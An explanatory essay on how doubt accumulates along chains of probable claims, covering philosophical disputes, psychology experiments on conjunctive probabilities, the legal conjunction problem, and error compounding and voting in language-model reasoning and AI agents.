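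Soares suggested testing a chain by building another for the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that it works only if survival requires all three conditions, which it pretty clearly doesn't. For example, a fairly easy problem might be solved in ten years.

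Carlsmith answered more broadly that some claims are more conjunctive than others. It makes sense to split up a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them, and then multiply the probabilities. But he thought that if one underlying cause would make several steps succeed together, the argument should include that cause as a premise. His example of such a cause was whether Trump was a really effective campaigner.

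Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 15 percent chance that Trump was such a campaigner, with a 95 percent chance of passing each stage if he was and a 40 percent chance if he wasn't. His overall chance of passing any single stage is then about 48 percent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.3 percent. The actual probability of passing all six is 11.4 percent, nearly all of it from the case where he is effective. If he passes the first four, the chance that he passes the other two rises to 79 percent, close to the probability implied by the markets.

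### When a claim can be true without the one before it

Ignoring other ways a claim could be true can make both the steps of an argument and its conclusion look too improbable. Suppose someone believes a woman told a close friend that she is planning to leave her husband, and concludes that she is planning to leave. She may be planning to leave even if she told nobody. We leave out this possibility if we only multiply the probability that she told the friend by the probability that she is planning to leave given that she told the friend.

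Let p be the probability of the earlier claim. Let a be the probability of the next claim if the earlier one is true, and b its probability if the earlier one is false. Then

P(next claim) = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

This formula makes at every link the allowance that the earlier formula with t made once for a whole chain. It requires no assumption of independence, and a claim supports the next one whenever a is greater than b.

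If ten claims each support the next, the first has a probability of 0.9, and a is 0.9 at every step, then the probability of the last claim depends heavily on b.

| b | 2nd claim | 5th claim | 10th claim | 100th claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.664 | 0.554 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The probabilities settle at b/(1 − a + b), the value that the formula leaves unchanged. This value is 0, 0.5 and 0.833 for the three rows.

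If each 0.9 holds regardless of what happened earlier in the chain, the probability that all ten claims are true is 0.349 in every row. The tenth claim has that same probability only when b is zero. Setting b to zero is about right for the genealogist's line of fathers, but wrong for a row of witnesses passing on a story that might well be true anyway.

A small b can also add up over a long chain. When b is 0.1, the tenth claim has a 31 percent chance of being true if at least one of the ten is false. This is because an early claim may be false and a later one true by luck, and the claims after that again have 90 percent support. A judge who used 0.1 as the value of t for the whole chain would therefore set t too low.

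### Why distant claims lose their influence

By the same formula, changing the first of n claims from certainly false to certainly true raises the probability of the last by (a − b) to the power n − 1. For ten claims with a at 0.9, that is 0.387 when b is 0, 0.134 when b is 0.1, and 0.0003 when b is 0.5. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) named their book *Fading Foundations* after the way the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer. They find the same effect in networks, where claims support one another along many branches.

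Because of this effect, a long chain need not end in near-certain falsehood, but the effect does little to support the arguer's case. With b at 0.5, the tenth claim has a probability of about 0.833 whether the first is true or false, so proving the first adds almost nothing to the case for the tenth. The high probability comes from the values of a and b, especially for the last few links, so a critic should ask how the arguer knows them.

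The first claim can keep most of its influence even in a long chain if the links come close enough to entailment, so that each claim is almost certain if the previous one is true and almost impossible if it is false. Suppose b is zero and the doubt about successive links halves each time, from 5 percent to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. The product of all the values of a never falls below 0.90, so the first claim keeps at least 90 percent of its influence however long the chain becomes.

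Atkinson and Peijnenburg put such chains in an "exceptional class" and say that the vast majority of chains lie outside it. Their claim is about the possible values of a and b, not about how often people rely on each kind of argument. Mathematicians, for example, try to make every link an entailment. If one lemma in a proof is false, the next may still have some chance of being true, but no mathematician would publish a theorem based on that chance.

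### Whether something has to be certain

The missing b was central to a dispute between two philosophers that lasted more than twenty years. Clarence Irving Lewis, an American, argued in 1929 that a probable belief must ultimately rest on something certain, and in 1946 he wrote that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain". A claim is probable because of some evidence, which may itself be only probable because of other evidence, and so on. Lewis thought that if this never stopped, the claim's probability would be a product of infinitely many numbers below 1, which would go to zero.

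Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, called this a remnant of rationalism. He pictured knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". He also found Lewis's mathematical error, which was to multiply each claim's probability given its evidence by the probability of the evidence, without adding the chance that the claim is true although the evidence is false.

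Bertrand Russell made the same mistake independently in 1948. According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter the following March, and Russell acknowledged it three weeks later. Lewis held to his view, and at a meeting in 1951 he doubted that anyone could prove that an endless series of this kind converges to a number other than zero. Reichenbach never produced an example, but the table row where b is 0.5 is one.

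Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, give an even shorter reason. If a claim has some chance of being true whether its evidence is true or false, then it has some chance of being true. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 for the final link, the claim's probability can't fall below 0.1, whatever the earlier links are. They accept that Lewis's reasoning suits some situations better, but consider Reichenbach's position the general one.

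So Lewis was wrong that the probability has to vanish. Whether an endless chain of reasons could justify anyone is a harder question. *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support* describes Atkinson and Peijnenburg's result as showing that probabilities can be assigned to an endless series so that every claim supports the one before it and the first is highly probable. A follower of Lewis can accept that and still ask what justifies the values of a and b. If those values are only probable too, the follower can demand a foundation for them as well.

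In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that a careful person who judges something probable should lower their confidence because their judgment is fallible. But their judgment about their own fallibility is also fallible, which calls for another reduction, and then another. Hume concluded that if people followed this reasoning to the end, no belief would survive, and that only human nature stops them from doing so.

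The philosopher W. V. Quine noticed in lectures in 1946 that an endless product need not reach zero, as the example of the halving doubts shows. But a belief's probability stays above zero this way only if each new doubt is much smaller than the last. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that the probabilities should not simply be multiplied. They prove that an endless series of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form as an endless chain of claims, so Hume's argument should also include the b that Lewis forgot.

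Suppose a shopkeeper adds up a bill and would be 90 percent confident of the total if her judgment were sound. If it isn't, the total still has a 50 percent chance of being right. Allowing a 10 percent chance that her judgment is unsound lowers her confidence from 90 to 86 percent. If she doubts that estimate in the same way, and then doubts the doubt, her confidence falls to 84.4 percent and then to 83.8 percent. It never drops below 83.3 percent, however many times she repeats this. Hume's conclusion would follow if the total were certain to be wrong whenever her judgment was unsound.

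## How people and courts judge chains of probable claims

People who judge a chain by intuition usually overestimate the probability that all its claims are true. Psychologists have shown this with marbles and spinners, where the correct answer is known. Courts face the same problem whenever a claimant has to prove several things, and legal scholars disagree about whether it leads to wrong verdicts.

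### Bets on marbles and spinners

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe one of her problems in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. The first bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second was on drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag in which 90 percent were red. Most people preferred the second bet, although its probability of winning is only 0.478, compared with 0.5 for the first. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red, which has a probability of 0.522.

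Choices like these show the direction of an error but not its size, because someone who put the chance of seven reds at 0.51 would pick the same bet as someone who put it at 0.9. The participants were also school-age students, according to *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability* (Yousif and Keil, 2020).

In 1969, Paul Slovic compared a bet on one event with a bet on four events all happening, choosing the probabilities so that the two bets were equally good. For instance, a single event with a probability of 0.656 is as likely as four independent events all happening when each has a probability of 0.9. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) reports that people were much less willing to take the single-event bet.

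Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, simulated situations in which a person succeeds only by choosing correctly at every stage, like a traveller choosing transport for each part of a journey. Earlier experiments had suggested to Cohen and colleagues that many people add the chances at the different stages instead of multiplying them. With a one-in-four chance at each of two stages, adding gives one half, but the right answer is one in sixteen. But people can't have been adding the chances in Bar-Hillel's problem, because two chances of 0.9 already come to more than 1.

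Fischhoff showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for a numerical estimate of the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The correct answers were 0.002, 0.016 and 0.125. The chance of all three stopping on black can't be higher than the chance for the least likely arrow alone, yet only 22.3 percent of people stayed within this limit in all 12 sets. When the correct answer was 0.002, even those who exceeded the limit no more than twice gave an average answer at least five times too high. They had judged single spinners fairly accurately, so the errors came from combining the probabilities.

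These more careful people also gave answers about twice as high when the three spinners had equal probabilities as when the probabilities were very unequal, although the joint probability was the same. For a joint probability of 0.125, the equal version had three chances of 0.5, and the most unequal had 0.25, 0.59 and 0.84. Fischhoff thought they were paying attention to the one small probability in the unequal set. Someone following the weakest-link rule would behave in roughly this way, though the pattern disappeared in a group that saw the probabilities as numbers instead of spinners.

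Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience makes people less likely to overestimate the chance that two events both happen. Twenty-nine students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, learned what five boxes contained by watching marbles being drawn from them. On average, they overestimated the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box by 3 or 4 percentage points, and the probability of drawing particular kinds from two boxes by 17 or 18 points. Watching more draws made the students better at ranking the pairs from less to more likely but did not reduce the overestimation.

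Nilsson and colleagues found that most students' answers fitted a weighted average of the two events' probabilities better than their product. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95, and the lower one gets 80 percent of the weight. The average is 0.59, while the product is 0.475. If both probabilities are 0.9, the average is 0.9 whatever the weights. The model covers only pairs, but a person who averaged the same way across the ten-step argument would give it 0.9, as Pollock did for different reasons.

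In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants memory aids for the single probabilities. Participants then overestimated less, and multiplication described their judgments better. This suggests that part of the difficulty is remembering the numbers. Averaging may not fully explain the overestimation, though. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimation.

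### A chain of twenty draws

The experiments so far used between two and seven steps. Yousif and Keil used longer chains, although they were studying the chance that at least one of many events happens. They asked 100 adults to imagine drawing 20 times from a jar with one red marble and 19 blue ones, putting the marble back each time. Drawing no red marble means drawing blue 20 times, a chain of 20 steps at 95 percent each. Its probability is 0.358, nearly the same as that of the ten-step argument. The average answer was 61.5 percent.

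Yousif and Keil also varied the number of draws, using 20 draws from a jar of 20 marbles, 100 from a jar of 100, and 300 from a jar of 300, with one red marble in each jar. People put the chance of drawing at least one red at about 42, 38 and 38 percent, respectively. The correct answer is 63 or 64 percent in every case, so these figures don't show whether people notice the effect of length when it matters. A better test would keep the probability of each step at 90 percent and change only the number of steps.

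The error also reversed when Yousif and Keil changed the story. They told people about a button they could press 100 times, with a 1 percent chance of a prize on each press. The chance of at least one prize is about 63 percent, as it is for the 100-marble jar, but people overestimated it, which means they underestimated the chance of 100 failures in a row. The researchers suspect that people wrongly see the presses as causally connected. Because the error can go in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount will not reliably correct an intuitive judgment of a chain.

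### Treating a probable step as certain

In real arguments, people rarely see all the probabilities at once. They draw one conclusion, then use it to reach the next. Psychologists call this cascaded inference, and Schum (1973) noted that the chains are often long. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) gives the example of a doctor who uses the condition of a patient's lungs to diagnose a disease, but has to infer that condition from the sound the chest makes when thumped.

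Suppose that 99 percent of patients with the disease have fluid in a lung, compared with 1 percent of other patients. A doctor who is certain there is fluid should multiply the odds of disease by 99. But if thumping the chest gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is fluid, the doctor will hear what sounds like fluid in 79.4 percent of patients with the disease (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01) and 20.6 percent of the others (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99). Hearing that sound should therefore multiply the odds by only about 3.9.

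Unreliability reduces the force of weaker evidence much less. If fluid were present in two-thirds of patients with the disease and one-third of those without it, knowing for certain that a patient had fluid would double the odds of disease, and the unreliable thump would still multiply them by 1.5.

Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two shortcuts. A person can reason "as if" the report were perfectly reliable, which gives a factor of 99 in the first example. Or the person can make a "best guess" about what the report shows, work out what would follow if that guess were true, and then reduce the answer slightly. Multiplying 99 by the 80 percent reliability still gives 79, about 20 times the correct factor. Charles Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) studied the second shortcut in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*.

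Johnson summarises two experiments by Schum and two colleagues in which people saw evidence only in brief flashes, so they couldn't be sure what they had seen. They drew conclusions that were too strong, and the error was larger when the evidence would have been stronger if certain. The researchers thought people hadn't realised that strong evidence loses more of its force than weak evidence when reliability drops by the same amount.

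In 1977 Slovic and colleagues reported that laboratory studies of cascaded inference had consistently found that people drew overly extreme conclusions. Johnson's results were more mixed. He gave 22 American soldiers reports from sources of known reliability and asked for their odds between two hypotheses. Most of the odds were too cautious, and they were generally too high only for the least reliable sources. Johnson concluded that the soldiers were multiplying by the reliability, a method that becomes less accurate as sources become less reliable. Their general caution about evidence probably hid some of the error.

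More recent research calls the same habit "digitization" because it turns a probability into a 0 or a 1. *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who works out the chance of rain, then treats rain as certain or impossible when estimating whether a party will be cancelled. Samuel Johnson, Merchant and Keil found the pattern across eight studies in *Belief digitization*. But in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, people who had to choose an action when they were unsure what kind of object they faced mostly considered more than one possibility.

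People can even have good reasons to commit to the likeliest answer. In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker simulated an observer who first decides which category an object belongs to and then estimates one of its features. In one setting, committing to a category gave better estimates when the observer had at least an 81 percent chance of choosing the right one. Averaged over all cases, considering every category gave better estimates unless a lot of noise, such as from poor memory, was added after the first decision.

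That is a defence of committing to a probable claim once. Someone who commits at every step makes the mistake Plantinga warned about and ends with a figure that reflects only the last step. For example, an argument with nine steps at 60 percent and a tenth at 90 percent would seem 90 percent certain.

### Why listing stages can have the opposite effect

The multiple-stage fallacy makes conclusions look too improbable, but these experiments mostly found that people judge chains of events too probable. In Bar-Hillel's task, participants knew the probability of each draw and combined the probabilities by intuition, whereas Nate Silver guessed a probability for each of Trump's six stages and multiplied the six together.

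| Task | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Combine known chances by intuition | Joint probability too high |
| Draw a conclusion from an uncertain earlier one | Confidence too high, especially if the earlier one is shaky |
| Guess a chance for each stage, then multiply | Joint probability too low if the guesses are too cautious |

Nilsson and colleagues describe an early study by Wyer in which people estimated the chance that someone had one attribute, the chance that they had another, and the chance that they had both. The estimates for having both attributes closely followed the product of the two separate estimates but were systematically higher. So multiplying people's estimates for the parts gives a lower figure than asking them about the whole.

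The lower figure isn't always more accurate. Some attributes tend to occur together, so their joint probability is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Estimates for the individual steps can also be too low. The earlier reader's overcautious estimates for ten steps multiplied to 0.349, when the right answer was 0.904. An intuitive judgment of 0.6 for the whole argument would have been closer, because overestimating the combined probability would have partly offset underestimating each step.

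### Two elements at 60 percent

In a civil trial, the claimant usually has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. For example, a pedestrian might have to prove that a driver was careless and that the accident, not an old injury, caused her back pain. If the two elements are independent and the evidence makes each 60 percent likely, she wins, although the probability that both are true is only 36 percent. Another claimant whose independent elements are 99 percent and 49 percent likely loses, even though the probability that both are true is higher, at 48.5 percent.

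This is the conjunction problem, and it gets worse with more elements. If five independent elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all five are true is 0.078. Two independent, equally likely elements are jointly more likely than not only if each has a probability above 0.707.

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1977 that legal proof doesn't follow the ordinary rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists him among the writers who devised cases where holding someone liable seems wrong even though they probably are. In his best-known case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. A spectator chosen at random probably didn't pay, but it would be unjust to hold that spectator liable on the numbers alone.

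Cohen proposed a different scale, which measures how thoroughly the evidence has ruled out the relevant reasons for doubt. On this scale, a conjunction is as well supported as its least supported part, so the pedestrian's two elements together are as well proved as either one. The approach suits a court that wants to know whether the parties have properly tested each allegation. It also avoids penalising a claimant because a statute happens to list five elements instead of two. A probabilist can reply that splitting an element into parts doesn't lower the joint probability, provided the parts get correspondingly higher probabilities. But Cohen's scale has the same defect as Pollock's rule: extra doubtful elements don't weaken the whole case unless one of them is the weakest.

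### Comparing whole stories

The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer, rather than scoring the elements of a claim one by one. Under their relative plausibility theory, the claimant in a civil case wins if the better explanation includes all the elements. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), they say this account is replacing probability theory as the best explanation of how legal proof works.

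Comparing the two sides' stories helps with the conjunction problem because the defendant's story is a conjunction too. Suppose the driver says that he was careful and that the back pain comes from an old injury. If each of the pedestrian's two claims has a probability of 0.6, each of the driver's has a probability of 0.4. The driver's story then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the pedestrian's story, at 0.36, is more than twice as likely.

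But that leaves a combined probability of 0.48 for the two mixed stories, in which the driver was careless but the pain is old, or he was careful and the accident caused the pain. The pedestrian ought to lose in both. If the driver may argue that at least one element is false, his position has a probability of 0.64. Comparing stories therefore avoids the problem only if the court ignores the mixed ones, and it is hard to see why it should.

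Others think the theories differ less than this dispute suggests. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* argues that the conjunction problem affects both theories but doesn't seriously threaten accuracy in either, and that relative plausibility better describes how advocates present cases and how jurors process information. Aitken, Taroni and Bozza (2022) maintain that a probabilistic approach can answer Allen and Pardo's criticisms, including the difficulty of handling evidence that each side says supports its own story.

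### Elements that stand or fall together

Many probabilists reply that elements are seldom independent. If the pedestrian's two elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. It exceeds 0.5 if the second element has a probability above about 0.83 given that the first is true. This could happen if one witness's evidence supports both elements.

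Whether this reply works depends on which question the jury answered. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that his carelessness caused the crash. The second element can't be true unless the first is, so if the jury thinks the second is 60 percent likely, the two are jointly 60 percent likely as well. But jurors may first decide whether the driver was careless and then ask whether, supposing he was, his carelessness caused the crash. The second answer is then a conditional probability, and if both answers are 60 percent, the joint probability is 36 percent despite the close connection between the elements. A verdict form that records only "yes" and "yes" doesn't show which figure applies.

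Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, think the paradox matters little, if at all. They would drop the assumption that proving each element is enough to win and treat it as only necessary, so a jury could find each element probable and still reject the whole claim. This removes the contradiction, but jurors then have to judge the joint probability, which the marble experiments suggest they would overestimate. If they averaged the probabilities of the two elements, the pedestrian's claim would probably succeed, because the average of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6.

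English judges have disagreed over whether to use such calculations at all. In 2018 the Court of Appeal criticised a trial judge's probabilistic reasoning in *Re A*, a case about children. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) concluded that this criticism was unjustified and that the probability statements they examined were valid and useful. Mostyn was a High Court judge at the time. They also discuss what they call the Binary Method, under which a court treats a fact as having happened if it finds it more likely than not, and otherwise as not having happened.

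The Binary Method makes the best-guess short cut a rule of law. This is practical because people need to know what the court has decided, and later hearings can't reopen every earlier doubt. But when one finding is the basis for another, the doubt about the first is left out of the calculation. If the first finding has a probability of 0.6, and the second has a probability of 0.6 given the first, the second is treated as a fact even though the probability that both are true is only 0.36.

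None of this establishes how jurors treat separate elements. The marble and spinner studies are indirect evidence, because their participants weren't hearing a trial and had to give a joint probability or choose a bet. A direct experiment could show mock jurors the same trial with two, four or six contested elements, keep each element equally well supported, and see whether verdicts for the claimant become less common. They should become less common if jurors combine the elements. But some claims will also fail if jurors rule on each element separately, because a juror may doubt one of them, so the researchers would also need to record each juror's findings on the elements.

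### A judge who rules on one step at a time

In AI debate, a human judge who rules only on the leaves of an argument is much like a juror filling in a verdict form. If the judge accepts each step that is more likely than not, ten independent steps with a probability of 0.6 each will all be accepted, but the probability that all ten are true is only 0.006. The judge may still have assessed every step correctly. Asking the judge for an overall impression at the end would probably produce too high an estimate.

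It should help to have the judge estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps are true, and have a computer multiply the estimates. Nilsson and colleagues' work on memory aids also suggests this. The method would keep the judge from averaging the probabilities or treating accepted steps as certain, but the judge could still commit the multiple-stage fallacy by making the estimates too low.

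A professional judge has more time than a student in a laboratory and must often give written reasons, which might expose a forgotten doubt. Elementary training in statistics alone may not stop people from losing track of doubt, since most of the Basel students had studied the subject. An AI judge can easily multiply ten numbers once it has them, but experiments on people can't show whether it keeps track of doubt while reading an argument in ordinary prose. Researchers would have to test the AI judge itself on arguments of different lengths, with every step equally likely to be right.

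## How errors build up in machine reasoning and long proofs

AI systems write out long chains of reasoning, and researchers can often check every step against a known answer, which courts and historians can seldom do. This makes the results a good test of the product rule. The simplest version, the constant-error model, assumes that every step has the same chance e of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. The probability that all n steps succeed is then (1 − e)^n. The ten-step argument is the case where e is 0.1 and n is 10.

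### A prediction of doom

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the model in March 2023 to argue that the usual kind of language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, was "doomed". He assumed that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. If that chance is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. His slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

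The prediction has held up poorly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI had written a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the problem to the assumptions that errors are independent and permanent. The algebra is correct, but those assumptions may not hold for systems guided by a checker.

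A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* had similarly argued that a model that writes out its reasoning can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that errors concentrate at a few key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the total. If each key token has a 1 percent chance of error and the others have none, all the tokens in a 100-token text will be correct 90 to 95 percent of the time.

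### Adding numbers, turn after turn

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved LeCun's formula for the number of steps. If every step has the same error rate e, a system can complete about ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps with probability s. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 of them, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on single steps therefore lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same probability of success.

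They then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

The five largest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5 percent per turn, so the error rate must have risen after the first turn.

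To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, though very large models mostly avoided this decline. When more of them were wrong, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no better protected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

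Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier mistakes, can begin only after the first error, so it can't explain why flawless runs become rare. After that error, it lowers the chance of recovery. It also makes average step accuracy misleading when used in the product rule, because the average includes steps that follow mistakes, while the chain rule needs each step's accuracy when all earlier steps are right.

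Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions such models could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, that means one error in about 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all three.

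### Half-lives for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, used less artificial tasks than running totals. It ran agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools) on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long people needed for each. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length would square the probability of success.

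Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes. From this, Ord's model predicts an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take 19 minutes, while METR estimated that the AI reached that rate on tasks of 15 minutes. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, which has an extra parameter. He called the evidence only suggestive, however, and asked for a formal comparison.

Some of the results did not fit a constant failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, puts the task length for 80 percent success at a quarter to a sixth of the length for 50 percent, where a constant rate implies about a third. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. Ord thought people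 might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the graph combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis that uses the Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^k).

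The parameter λ sets the timescale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, the change matters a great deal at the extremes:

| | Constant rate | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a ten-hour task | 0.1% | 6.3% |
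| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's original curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time is 20 times the Weibull's. Ord concludes that the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable are "deeply uncertain".

### Falling curves with constant error rates

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like the Weibull one can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, even though it seems to, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

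Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks (81 percent of the easy ones and 1 percent of the hard ones). If it had the same 50 percent chance each hour on every task, it would complete only 25 percent of two-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, yet it seems to do much better in the second hour than in the first. Zhao shows that the curves fitted to AI agents are compatible even with a failure rate that rises within each task.

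Running the same task twice helps to separate the explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds on both attempts at a one-hour task 41 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if the attempts were independent, because both attempts share the task's difficulty. To infer the failure rate within a task from such results, however, an analyst must assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be as a complete task.

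Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments on two openly available models, using tasks whose steps a computer could check. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the same opening steps every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause of the drop. So a 90 percent success rate measured on steps in short arguments may be too high for the same steps in a long one.

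The constant-error model still describes many results well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs covering 36 combinations of model and task. It compared constant-error decay with a straight line and a threshold, and constant-error decay fitted 28 combinations best. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The paper didn't test a curve with a gradually changing error rate, so it doesn't settle the dispute over k.

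### Repairs and clusters

Even a small chance of repairing mistakes can make a long chain of reasoning much more reliable. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and, after going wrong, a 20 percent chance at each step of noticing and fixing the mistake. The earlier formula for a claim that can be true even if the one before it is false applies here, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.2. The probability of being on track settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. Without repairs, it would fall to about 0.37 after 100 steps and keep falling.

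When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they found that agents based on an early version of GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while a newer model was markedly better at adapting. Agents still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback. Historical arguments give little such feedback, so the rates at which agents fix their errors in programming may not carry over to them.

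Errors also cluster, because most failures happen on hard tasks and one mistake can cause others. As with the author's book, clustering leaves more runs free of errors at the same average error rate, but it weakens the common remedy of asking several times and taking a vote.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading language models could solve it with five or six disks but failed almost completely beyond that. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

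The MAKER system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model has to return the next move and the new positions. MAKER collects answers until one is three votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.

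A plain vote among three already helps. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of the three are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each of three independent attempts at a step is right with probability p = 0.9, a majority vote is right with probability 0.729 + 0.243, or 0.972. Taking such a vote at each step of the ten-step argument raises the probability that all ten steps are right from 0.349 to 0.753. If p is below one half, the vote is less likely to be right than a single attempt.

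MAKER's rule is stricter. With only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³), or 0.9986 when p is 0.9. It needs an average of only 3.7 answers per step, because most votes end after three answers.

| | One answer per step | Majority of three | Three votes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each answer 90% reliable | 0.349 | 0.753 | 0.986 |
| 1,048,575 steps, each answer 99.9% reliable | almost 0 | 0.043 | 0.999 |

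The second row is close to MAKER's situation, since the model made roughly one error in 1,000 short answers.

These figures assume that the voters err independently. Suppose each voter is still right on 90 percent of steps, but on 5 percent of steps they all make the same mistake. A majority of three then gets 94.2 percent of steps right, and the probability that all ten steps are right is 0.55. Adding more voters could not raise that probability above 0.60.

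Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors.

Voting on each step is very different from voting on finished answers. If three systems each work through the whole ten-step argument, at least two complete it without error only 28 percent of the time, which is less often than a single system does. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their running-total task.

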